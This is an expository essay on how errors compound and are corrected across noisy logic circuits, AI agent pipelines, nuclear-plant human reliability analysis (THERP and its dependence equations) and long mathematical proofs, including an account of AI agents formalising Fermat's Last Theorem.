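This is 5.9% for gates with 5% noise, 14.6% for 10% and 31% for 15%. It reaches 50% at ε = 1/6, and above that the expression under the square root is negative. Majority gates with more noise than this add errors faster than they remove them, so the signal decays until the output is no better than a coin flip.

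Majority gates can also compute. Fixing one of the three inputs at 0 turns the gate into an AND gate, and fixing it at 1 turns it into an OR gate. A designer can therefore alternate computing and restoring. With 1% noise, a computing gate that reads two inputs, each with a 1.4% error rate, is wrong at most 3.8% of the time. A majority vote over three independent copies of that step returns the error to about 1.4%. The error at a restored level never rises above 1.5%, no matter how many levels the circuit has.

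This scheme doubles the depth. Von Neumann showed that, in general, a reliable noisy circuit need be only a constant factor deeper than a noiseless one. But Evans and Schulman's limit implies that, for functions with very many inputs, circuits of two-input gates must be at least 6% deeper at 1% noise and at least 44% deeper at 5% noise.

The number of gates grows much more. Each restored level needs three copies of everything below it, so a noiseless tree of 10 levels and 1,023 gates becomes a noisy one of about 48 million.

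### How wide must the circuit be?

The number of gates grows this quickly because the scheme uses every result only once. Such a circuit is called a formula, a tree in which each gate feeds at most one other gate. The carpet calculation was also a formula. A general circuit can send one result to several places, which reduces the number of gates but also lets a single error spread to all those places.

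Reuse allows a repair scheme that needs fewer gates. A bundle of three gates replaces each relay in the chain, and each gate reads all three outputs of the previous bundle and takes the majority. If one gate flips, the gates in the next bundle still read a correct majority. The bundle loses the bit only if at least two of its gates flip, which happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. When ε is 1%, the bundle therefore behaves like a single relay with a noise level of 0.03%.

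Wider bundles preserve the bit more reliably, provided each gate can read the whole bundle. The table shows how often most of the bundle still has the right bit when each gate has 1% noise.

| Gates per bundle | After 100 levels | After 10,000 levels | After 1,000,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |
| 7 | above 99.9% | 99.7% | 75% |
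| 9 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 98.8% |

Information fades in a bundle of any fixed width. But every two extra gates make it last nearly 30 times as long, so the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the depth. Similarly, Gács (1986) argues that computers built from unreliable parts must keep repairing any information they store because it decays, and that this takes massive parallelism.

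If a circuit's width is fixed, no arrangement of its parts can stop the fading. In *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications*, Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) treat a whole layer of noisy units as one channel, whereas Evans and Schulman add up separate paths. Their theorem implies that a layer of w units with independent noise at rate ε destroys at least a fraction (4ε(1 − ε))ʷ of the information reaching it. For three units with 1% noise, this minimum loss is only 0.006% per layer, but over enough layers almost nothing survives.

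Circuits that compute need similar redundancy. In von Neumann's multiplexing scheme, a bundle of wires carries each bit, and a layer of majority gates follows every computing level. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) gives the required redundancy as proportional to the logarithm of the circuit's size. The number of votes MAKER needs per move grows the same way for the same reason.

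### Exact thresholds

The limit of 1/6 came from one particular repair method, so a better method might have tolerated more noise. For formulas with three-input gates, Hajek and Weller proved that none can. Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs k. Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, gives their threshold as

½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)),

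where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If all gates have the same noise level and it is below the threshold, formulas can compute any function reliably. At or above the threshold, they cannot. For two-input gates the threshold is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%.

Researchers know less about circuits that reuse results. The path argument rules out reliable computation once k(1 − 2ε)² is 1 or less, but the true noise threshold may be lower.

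| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Known upper limit for circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Unger believes that the formula thresholds apply to circuits as well, and that the gap exists only because circuits are harder to analyse.

These thresholds also assume that every gate is equally noisy, and Unger proves that making some gates less noisy can do harm. At some noise level below 8.9%, formulas of two-input gates work if every gate has exactly that level, but fail for almost all functions if an adversary can make some of the gates perfect. Close to the threshold, information survives best when each wire is 0 about 61% of the time. The expected noise helps to keep the wires at that balance, and perfect gates disturb it. The problem disappears at low enough noise, and a manufacturer can also avoid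 it by testing gates and grouping similar ones together.

Noise in just one type of gate can also prevent reliable computation. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) studies formulas built from noisy AND and XOR gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. If the AND gates have more than 1/6 noise, the formulas cannot reliably compute functions of many inputs, even if the XOR gates are almost perfect.

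### From gates to answers

The theory applies most directly to physical faults in the hardware that runs AI models. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) trained language models on simulated hardware that made random arithmetic errors. Larger models tolerated the errors better, and the share of each model's capacity used to correct them stayed bounded as the models grew. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components*, use Evans and Schulman's factor to bound how much a faulty receiver, such as one on a satellite exposed to radiation, can infer from a noisy signal. When all of the receiver's logic is noisy, they obtain only a conservative bound, which no known construction reaches.

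The main lesson for trees of human or model answers is that a fixed error rate per step does not by itself make a deep computation unreliable. But von Neumann's repairs need copies that a simple gate can compare, and paragraphs of text are harder to compare than bits. They also need the copies to fail independently, because voting can't correct an error that every copy makes. If each step has a 2% chance of producing the same error in every copy, a 100-step chain has only a 13% chance of being flawless, however many copies vote.

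An ordinary decomposition tree has no copies to compare. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) points out that the inputs to a restoring gate are redundant, while the workers below a node in a tree of AI agents do different subtasks. The paper counts how many findings from the leaves reach the root. If an agent that receives b findings keeps each with probability r(b), the expected number that survive grows from level to level when b × r(b) is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. This threshold has the same form as Evans and Schulman's, with the number of inputs multiplied by the share that gets through.

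A task that needs every finding can fail even above this threshold. In records of AI research agents, He found that when a search returned ten results, the agent's next message mentioned about 35% of them. If a tree with three levels of agents kept findings at that rate, about 44 out of 1,000 would reach the root. That is well above the threshold, but any particular finding would have only a 4% chance of getting there. These figures probably overstate the loss, because He counts a result as lost even if the agent had no use for it.

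*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) adds the missing redundancy by having several model calls answer each step and taking the majority answer, so 2f + 1 calls can tolerate f wrong answers. The majority is guaranteed to be right only if no more than f calls are wrong, and shared mistakes make that less likely.

Aksu proves thresholds for voting and for checking. Voting helps if each worker is right more than half the time on a two-way choice. A check helps if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, and each check an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is right by the ratio of those two probabilities. In one example, a tree has 121 nodes, workers are right 55% of the time, and each check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Seven checks per node are enough for the root answer to be right 99% of the time. Each node would need about nine attempts on average,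 since a right answer often fails at least one of the seven checks.

Aksu's result is more favourable than von Neumann's in one respect, because it assumes that the system counts votes and combines verdicts without error, whereas von Neumann's majority gates are as unreliable as the rest of the circuit. Errors in the seven checks must also be independent, which they probably would not be if the same model were asked seven times to judge an answer.

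Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, use theory and an experiment to study chains in which a wrong step leaves no later sign of the error. If a system can only sample and vote at each step, the number of samples per step must grow with the logarithm of the chain's length, much like von Neumann's redundancy. With a perfect check at each step, the average number of attempts per step doesn't depend on the chain's length.

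In tests on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with very large numbers, GPT-6 Astra made an error on about 4.9% of steps. Under the product model, 45% of unchecked chains should succeed, and 51 out of 100 did. When a program checked the result after every four steps and had the model repeat any failed stretch, 99 out of 100 chains succeeded. This took the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain instead of 16.

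However, the checking program was exact, and few real tasks have one. Zhao and colleagues also found that the rate of wrong answers varied sharply between points in a chain, so a model that assumed independent errors at a single rate did not fit the repeated samples.

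## How do safety analysts multiply human error probabilities?

Analysts who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents also have to handle human errors that are unequally likely and depend on one another. One of the most widely used methods in their field, human reliability analysis, is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes the method. It was a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final version followed in 1983.

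An analyst using THERP splits a procedure into actions and looks up each action's human error probability in the handbook's tables. The analyst then draws an event tree, which forks at every action into a success branch and a failure branch. By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. Adding up the probabilities of the failing paths gives the chance that the procedure fails.

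### A procedure with four actions

Bell and Swain's *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983) works through an emergency in which a reactor has a small leak of cooling water. One part of the response has four actions. A senior operator in the control room must send a colleague to do three jobs elsewhere in the plant: check that a valve is closed, set the valves for a group of pumps, and seal the pump rooms.

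The handbook gives a 1% chance of forgetting each action. Bell and Swain double all four figures because the operators are under stress. They double the last three again because the colleague has to wear hot, uncomfortable protective clothing.

If the senior operator forgets to give the order, someone else may remind him. Bell and Swain estimate a 51% chance that nobody will, so the risk that the order is never given falls from 2% to about 1% (0.02 × 0.51).

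| Action | Handbook value | Adjusted value | Chance that the procedure fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the order | 1% | 1%, allowing for a reminder | 1.0% |
| Check the valve | 1% | 4% | 0.99 × 0.04 = 4.0% |
| Set the pump valves | 1% | 4% | 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 3.8% |
| Seal the pump rooms | 1% | 4% | 0.99 × 0.96² × 0.04 = 3.6% |

The last column adds up to 12.4%. Without the reminder, the total would be 13.3%. The adjustments for stress and clothing matter much more, since the unadjusted handbook values would give only 3.9%. Bell and Swain acknowledge that doubling a figure twice is cautious, and that some analysts might find it unreasonable.

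### Harmless errors and second chances

The operators who stay in the control room have a longer list of tasks, with 27 possible errors. The engineers who model the plant's equipment judged 16 of these errors inconsequential, including forgetting to close some ventilation dampers. They set two more aside for separate study because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. That left nine errors that could make the response fail.

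For one operator working alone, the nine adjusted error rates range from 0.2% to 5%, and the chance of at least one error is 15.3%. A second operator is in the room but is busy directing the colleague outside by telephone. Bell and Swain assume he catches about half of the first operator's mistakes, which lowers the chance of at least one error to 8.2%.

They then add a recovery branch for one of the nine errors. If both operators forget to watch the level in a water tank, an alarm sounds when the level gets low. The handbook gives a 5% chance that the operators miss this alarm, with about ten going off at once. Including the alarm lowers the chance of failure to 7.3%.

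Dependence between the two operators makes the largest difference. If the second operator's lapses had not depended on the first's, the chance of failure before adding the alarm would have been about 0.5% instead of 8.2%. Treating the 16 harmless errors as fatal would have raised the 8.2% to 13.9%.

Safety analysts still multiply error probabilities, but they adjust the inputs. They drop inconsequential errors, add branches for recoverable ones, and use conditional probabilities where one error makes another more likely. Bell and Swain advise adding most recovery branches only at a later stage. Leaving them out makes the estimated probability of failure too high, so analysts don't need to study a sequence of failures further if it still looks unimportant.

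### Predicted and observed failures

Most of the handbook's numbers are extrapolations from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, because data from the plants were scarce. In 1995, Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, in *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, tested a later procedure by Swain that also breaks a task into subtasks and combines their error probabilities. They used records of examinations in which licensed operators respond to simulated emergencies.

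The operators had attempted 4,071 safety-critical tasks and failed 45, or 1.1%. Examiners applied Swain's procedure to a random sample of 162 tasks, and their estimates implied about 89 failures among all 4,071, about twice as many as occurred. Allowing for chance, the true ratio of predicted to actual failures could be between about 1.2 and 4.

Swain had meant the procedure to be cautious. Most of the excess came from tasks with high predicted error rates, while the low predictions were close to the observed rates. Gore and colleagues also tested whether the predictions were unrelated to the tasks' true difficulty, and rejected that hypothesis at roughly the 1% significance level.

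A factor of two is fairly good for a method that relies so much on judgement. But the records covered individuals in examinations, not crews in accidents, so the test could not measure how often one operator catches another's mistake, which was the most important assumption in Bell and Swain's example.

### Five levels of dependence

The 51% in that example comes from one of THERP's five dependence equations. If the preceding action has failed, THERP replaces an action's own error probability, k, with a higher value that depends on how closely the analyst thinks the two actions are linked. The last two columns of the table apply the equations to two actions, each with an error probability of 0.003.

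| Dependence | Chance of failure after a failure | At k = 0.003 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.3% | 0.000009 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 5.3% | 0.00016 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 14.5% | 0.00044 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 50% | 0.0015 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.003 |

All five equations have the form a + (1 − a)k, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One can think of a as the share of cases in which the first failure makes the second certain, while in the rest the first failure has no effect on the second.

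Even low dependence makes a joint failure nearly 18 times as likely. For three such actions in a row, it raises the chance that all fail about 310-fold, from 0.000000027 to 0.0000084. Making the second of two actions a tenth as likely to fail would cut the chance of a joint failure by 90% under independence but by only 5% under low dependence.

This worries analysts because nuclear plants have several layers of protection, so a serious accident usually requires several failures together. As with any set of backups, assuming the failures are independent makes the risk look too small. Analysts' software discards combinations of failures whose calculated probability falls below a cut-off, so this assumption can also remove a dangerous combination before anyone has reviewed it.

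Analysts use judgement to choose a level of dependence. Bell and Swain tell the analyst to decide first whether the actions are completely independent or completely dependent. If they are neither, the analyst chooses low or high dependence when the case is clearly close to one extreme, and moderate dependence otherwise. The equations cover only positive dependence, so if a failure would make people more careful afterwards, the analyst has to estimate that effect directly.

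### Measuring dependence on a simulator

Yang and Park (2026) write in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 have no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the weights from an experiment. They used records of student operators, because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. The students followed a startup procedure that raised a reactor from 2% to 50% power. For each pair of actions, Yang and Park estimated how often students who failed the first also failed the second. If that share is c, rearranging THERP's general equation gives

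a = (c − k)/(1 − k).

Their eight published estimates of a are 20%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 53%, 53%, 100% and 100%. THERP's levels jump from about 14% for moderate dependence to 50% and then to 100%. All eight estimates are above 14%, and several fall between the handbook's levels. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, had already criticised THERP for covering the range of dependence inconsistently.

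The estimates are very uncertain, however. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, with one or two joint failures. One of the 100% figures comes from one student who failed both actions, and the other comes from two such students. If the true chance of a second failure were 50%, both of those students would still fail the second action a quarter of the time. Every published pair also had at least one joint failure, whereas a pair with none would have given an estimate of zero.

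Yang and Park also had to assume a value for k. They chose 0.1%, a standard figure from another method, because the error rates in their own data already included the effects of earlier failures. But the students failed some actions far more often, including one about a third of the time. Using that rate for k would lower one of the 53% estimates to 30%. The results suggest that "low dependence" may be too optimistic for closely linked steps, but they are too weak to replace the handbook's values.

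Yang and Park also looked for features of the actions that could predict dependence. Dependence was weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display, but stronger when they required different kinds of thinking, possibly because diagnosing a problem and acting on it are parts of one task. If so, an analyst who splits diagnosis from action should not expect the two to fail independently.

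### Floors on joint probabilities

Multiplying several small probabilities can produce an implausibly small figure. If five independent actions each have an error probability of 1%, all five would fail only once in ten billion attempts. But a single event, such as a crew member having a heart attack or the whole crew misunderstanding what was happening, could make all five fail.

NRC guidance therefore suggested that the joint probability of the human errors in one accident sequence should not go below about 0.00001 without justification. For three actions that each have an error probability of 0.003, the joint probability is about 370 times lower than this floor if the errors are independent, and slightly below it under low dependence.

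Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) review the arguments for and against such floors in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the study of a whole plant's accident risk.) Some later guidance lowered the floor to 0.000001. Presley and colleagues think the original figure may have been meant to prompt analysts to look for overlooked dependence, but many have treated it as an absolute limit.

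A floor on the joint probability keeps analysts from overlooking combinations of errors that may be important, and it allows for causes that the analysis leaves out. These causes are often mundane. In one review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most involved 6 to 12 small, individually insignificant failures. Poor maintenance, inadequate procedures and known but uncorrected faults were among the most common. Cheng and Mosleh (2025), in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis*, likewise find that shared organisational and design factors often cause dependence between errors but remain underexplored.

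Applying a floor everywhere can distort the results, though. Presley and colleagues describe two accident sequences whose joint error probabilities are both set to the floor of 0.00001 because an operator might have a heart attack. Adding them gives 0.00002, even though one heart attack could cause both sequences and should count only once. A floor can also make a plant with four or five chances to recover look no safer than one with two or three, and it gives the plant's managers no information about what to improve.

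### Modelling the shared cause

In newer methods, analysts try to identify why one failure would lead to another. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) describe the NRC's approach in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*. The analyst asks whether two actions involve the same equipment, function, people, place or procedure, and whether they happen close together in time. If every answer is no, the analyst treats the actions as independent. If a faulty procedure probably caused the first failure, and the crew must use it again with no chance to discover the fault, the analyst treats the second failure as certain.

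In other cases, the analyst lists the ways in which the first failure would make the second action harder. Each gets a probability, usually between 0.001 and 0.35. If these are d₁, d₂ and so on, the new error probability for the second action is

1 − (1 − k)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

This is the product model on a smaller scale, because the second action succeeds only if neither its ordinary risk nor any added risk causes it to fail.

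For example, a second action might have an error probability of 0.003 on its own. The first failure has given the crew a biased view of the situation, which adds a risk of 0.05, and left them less than twice the time they need, which adds a risk of 0.1. The probability of a second failure is then 0.148, close to THERP's figure for moderate dependence.

If the crew had more than four times as long as they needed, the calculation would no longer include time pressure and the figure would fall to 5.3%. THERP gives the same value for low dependence, because the two methods use the same equation when there is only one added risk. The advantage of the newer method is that the plant can see what to change.

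Kichline and colleagues treat two failures as independent if the crew succeeds at a relevant action between them. But current practice does not lower an action's error probability just because an earlier action succeeded. Minimum values for joint probabilities can also still apply. The guidance was open for public comment until January 2026, according to NRC's *Research Information Letter Report* (2025).

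Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, describe another approach, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published in its final form in 2025. The analyst groups actions that serve the same goal and adds a separate event that makes the whole group fail. If this event has probability s, two actions with an error probability of 0.003 both fail with probability

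s + (1 − s) × 0.003².

One such event is a crew concentrating on the wrong problem. When no other shared cause applies, its probability in the EPRI method is 0.0005 with less than an hour to recover and 0.00005 with more. The chance that both actions fail is then about 0.00051 or 0.00006, respectively, compared with 0.00016 at THERP's low dependence level.

The method also replaces the usual floor with a single event that can make almost any of the crew's actions fail. Because it is one event, the calculation can count it once even when it appears in many accident sequences, which avoids the double counting that Presley and colleagues describe. A peer review in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws, but the reviewers wanted a better-documented basis for choosing the groups. That choice is crucial because the analyst multiplies the remaining probabilities as if they were independent.

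## Why do long mathematical proofs survive mistakes in their steps?

Most published theorems stand, and mathematicians build on them for decades. Yet a proof looks more fragile than a nuclear plant, which has alarms and second operators to catch mistakes. Each line of a proof rests on earlier ones, so a single invalid inference breaks the argument. If a proof takes 10,000 inferences and its author gets one in a thousand wrong, the chance that it is flawless is about 1 in 22,000 under the product model.

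Even Henri Poincaré, one of the greatest mathematicians, called himself "absolutely incapable of adding without mistakes" (quoted in Viteri and DeDeo). Some philosophers conclude that proof does not deserve its special status. Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, calls this the reliability argument, which says that a proof written and checked by fallible people may be no more reliable than methods that prove nothing. For example, a common test for prime numbers runs a series of random trials, and a number that isn't prime has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing 20 of them. If the product model were right, few long proofs would be that reliable.

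The standard view of correctness makes it harder to explain why long proofs survive mistakes. It holds that an informal proof is correct if it corresponds to a formal derivation, in which every step follows a fixed logical rule. Such derivations are much longer than the proofs people read, and one wrong symbol can invalidate them. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, defends the standard view and argues that mathematicians' working methods let them meet this standard reliably. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, accepts Avigad's observations but thinks they fit the views of the standard view's critics just as well. Both look to mathematical practice to explain reliability, rather than to a very low error rate per line.

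### Hume on long accounts

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that nobody fully trusts a long sum, even though it is only a series of additions of two numbers. If each addition were certain, the total would be certain too, so Hume concluded that even the simplest addition must carry some doubt.

Hume then argued that someone who judges their arithmetic to be 99% reliable could be wrong about that, and could also be wrong about how likely that mistake is. He thought that each new doubt must lower the probability further, until nothing was left. The usual reply is that an estimate can be too low as well as too high. A person who thinks their reliability is equally likely to be 98% or 100% should still expect to be right 99% of the time.

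This reply stops the regress, but the errors in the sum still compound. Hume described how merchants dealt with those errors by laying out their accounts so that each figure could be checked against others. Suppose a clerk adds a thousand numbers and gets one addition in a thousand wrong, so the total is right 37% of the time. A second clerk does the same sum independently, and two wrong totals match one time in a hundred. When the clerks agree, their total is right 97% of the time, although neither has become more accurate. Their agreement is little evidence that the total is right if both misread the same smudged figure.

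Hume wrote that mathematicians become more confident in a proof as they reread it, more so when their friends approve it, and most of all when scholars in general accept it.

### Wrong proofs of true theorems

The product model gives the chance that a proof is flawless, but people who use a theorem mainly need it to be true. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. The theorem is true, so each of those proofs had a true conclusion despite its errors.

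Mathematicians usually try to prove things they already believe, often because many examples agree, so a theorem can be true even when its proof has a mistake. Suppose a proof has a thousand steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the theorem is still true in 90% of cases where the proof is flawed. The theorem is then true 94% of the time, even though the proof is flawless only 37% of the time.

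Prior belief probably explains much of why famous theorems survive. It explains less about the technical lemmas inside a proof, which may not have occurred to anyone until they were needed. Expectations can also be wrong, and Viteri and DeDeo cite Gödel's incompleteness theorem as a result that few people expected.

Prior belief also doesn't explain why the proofs themselves can so often be repaired. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles worked on it for a year, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and was close to giving up when he saw that an approach he had discarded earlier would work. The correct proof appeared in 1995 and was 129 pages long.

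If mathematicians can repair 99% of errors, the effective error rate in the 10,000-inference proof falls to one in 100,000 inferences, and the theorem has a valid proof about 90% of the time. Anyone can make the repair, at any time after publication.

### Repairs that worked and one that didn't

In 1965, the French mathematician Norbert Roby made a mistake in work that a large body of later research built on. In some number systems, dividing by n! (the product 1 × 2 × … × n) is impossible, so xⁿ/n! has no obvious meaning. Roby constructed an algebraic object, the universal divided power algebra, that provides a substitute. Crystalline cohomology, an important tool in modern number theory, relies on this construction.

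The mistake came to light during work towards formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting its proof so that a computer can check every step. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, trace it to a single lemma. Write Γ_R(M) for the object that Roby builds from ingredients M over a number system R. In an earlier paper, Roby had correctly shown how to convert it to another system S:

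S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M).

In the faulty lemma, he misquoted his own theorem, writing Γ_S(M) on the right-hand side. Roughly, he converted the object to the new number system but left the parts it was built from in the old one. His proof that the object has the required properties therefore failed.

The conclusion was still true, and the mistake caused no known harm in about sixty years. Most people who use the construction depend on its properties and not on Roby's argument for them. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had also sketched a different proof that avoids the error. Both their proof and the new one still use Roby's main idea of reducing the general problem to a simpler case. By December 2025, Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández had written out the repaired argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but it still assumed one proposition that they had not yet formalised.

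In a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky described two errors of his own. One was in the proof of a key lemma. From 1993, several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work, but none of them noticed the mistake. Voevodsky discovered it in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He could not save the lemma as stated, but a weaker version was enough for every application.

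The other error, in a paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov, could not be fixed because the paper's main result was false. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued from a counterexample that the result could not be true, but he could not say which step of the paper was wrong, and Voevodsky went on believing the result until 2013.

A repair can also be far larger than the error. Voevodsky recalled that replacing a faulty paragraph in a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch eventually took thirty pages of difficult argument.

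### Does reuse expose errors?

Frequent use tests a theorem, but a false one can still go unnoticed for decades. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem about limits of infinite sequences of algebraic objects. Other mathematicians used it until Amnon Neeman published a counterexample in 2002. Roos later proved a corrected version with one added condition, which holds in most of the settings where mathematicians work.

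Reuse tests a theorem only in the cases where people apply it. Suppose a theorem is false in 5% of the cases it is supposed to cover. If people applied it to 50 cases chosen at random from that whole range, the chance of never hitting a failure would be only about 8%. But mathematicians tend to work with well-behaved objects, so even hundreds of applications may never include a case where the theorem fails.

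The same habit limits the damage when the error is found, since later results have relied only on the part that was true. But long-lived errors are a biased sample, because a false theorem that led people to contradictions would probably have been noticed within a few years. The errors that last for decades are those whose false part little else depends on, so their harmlessness is weak evidence that errors in general are harmless.

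### A network instead of a chain

Proofs may also survive mistakes better than simple chains of steps because they contain more than one route to the same claim. Suppose a proof has two lines of argument, each with 100 steps and one error per thousand steps. If the theorem needs both lines, the proof fails 18% of the time. If either is enough, it fails only 0.9% of the time. The gain is smaller if the two lines share a weakness. For example, one shared lemma with a 2% chance of being wrong would raise the 0.9% to nearly 3%.

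Viteri and DeDeo studied how strong this effect could be in real proofs. They turned 48 computer-checked proofs, written in the Coq system, into networks where each node is a claim and each link connects a claim to one it relies on. They added four texts by human authors: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius on conic sections, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Wiles's paper on Fermat.

They then simulated a fallible reader, who holds each claim to be true or false and keeps revising these beliefs to fit the neighbouring claims. A claim becomes more credible if the claims it rests on seem true (deduction), and also if it leads to claims that seem true (abduction). If the reader misjudges a fraction ε of individual steps, each supporting neighbour multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 at an error rate of 1%. The reader initially gives each claim a 75% chance of being true.

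As the error rate falls below roughly 10%, the reader's confidence jumps from doubt to near certainty. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition, after sudden changes in physics such as freezing. The four-colour theorem has a network of 12,407 claims, yet at a 1% error rate the reader's belief in it averages 98.9%. Under the product model, the chance of completing that many steps without an error would be about 1 in 10⁵⁴. The reader's belief is even higher for most of the other theorems.

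As in noisy circuits, support weakens along any single path, but the number of paths between two claims can grow fast enough to make up for it. Viteri and DeDeo point out that the jump in confidence cannot happen in a simple chain or in a tree with limited branching. It requires claims that many others use, and in the proofs they studied, a few claims are used hundreds of times as often as the average one. Proofs also divide into tightly linked modules, so a reader can accept one part while still doubting the rest.

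The effect breaks down if readers trust abduction (reasoning from the theorem back to the steps that would explain it) far more than deduction. Belief then passes only from the theorem to the steps, so even excellent axioms cannot correct a mistaken belief in the theorem.

This fits how some mathematicians describe their certainty. Viteri and DeDeo quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that mathematicians who have absorbed a result are "not multiplying out probabilities of an oversight in each step". They feel they are describing a view that the steps helped them reach.

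However, the model explains confidence, which can be misplaced. Its rules treat truth and falsehood alike, so disbelief can spread through a network as easily as belief, and the initial 75% strongly influences which one spreads. Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of metaphysics set out in the style of Euclid, reaches 91% at the 1% error rate, close to the 94% for Wiles's paper, though few philosophers would say its arguments are nearly as secure. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a theorem with a logical error might gain the same explosive acceptance. To find out whether faulty proofs have a different structure, they would need a collection of them, which they did not have.

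### How many published proofs are wrong?

No one has a reliable figure for how many published proofs contain mistakes. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in *How to Write a Proof* that as many as a third of papers in mathematical journals may contain mistakes, including false theorems, but he relied on anecdotes. Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, connect the disagreement over whether mathematics is fallible to whether people look at mathematics in the making or the finished product. Many errors are caught before publication, such as the gap in Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which never reached a journal.

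Any list of known errors is biased because it contains only those that somebody noticed and reported. Experts often fix small slips without telling anyone, so the listed errors tend to be more serious than errors in general. Errors in papers that nobody reads carefully never reach the list, and those papers may contain many of the false theorems.

Peer review cannot always confirm that every step of a long proof is correct. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, relied on a lot of computer code. According to Avigad's *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, more than four years passed before the referees began work in earnest, and they warned that they could not vouch for the code. Hales responded by starting a project to have a computer check the entire proof.

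Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a community project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, is more worried about errors in the literature than most of his colleagues. In *Formalizing Fermat*, a talk in May 2025, he listed holes in some old mathematics among the project's unexpected results. In a blog post quoted in a forum thread begun by jlebar (2026), he says formalisation has made him more "paranoid about the mathematical literature". Yet he is still 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is right. The literature could contain many broken arguments while the famous theorems, which experts study most closely, remain sound.

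Formalisation could provide a better count because it forces someone to examine every step, not just the suspicious ones. The largest case so far came in August 2026, when AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, and the agents also had to prove the earlier results that argument depends on. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard wrote on his blog that the work follows the early literature faithfully and adds nothing to the mathematics. This is good evidence that a very long published argument had no fatal error.

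It is much weaker evidence of how many smaller errors the literature contained. Anthropic's announcement doesn't count them, and the agents could fix a slip in a paper without recording it. One famous proof also doesn't represent ordinary papers well, because generations of specialists had already studied it.

The agents' own mistakes are better documented. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, records that agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and that they caught several false ones early. On the ninth day, they found that one statement was false as written, corrected it, and proved everything in that branch within three hours. On the last day, a false lemma got past one reviewer, who had argued for a case without computing it. A second agent computed it and found a counterexample before anyone had written a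 proof that used the lemma.

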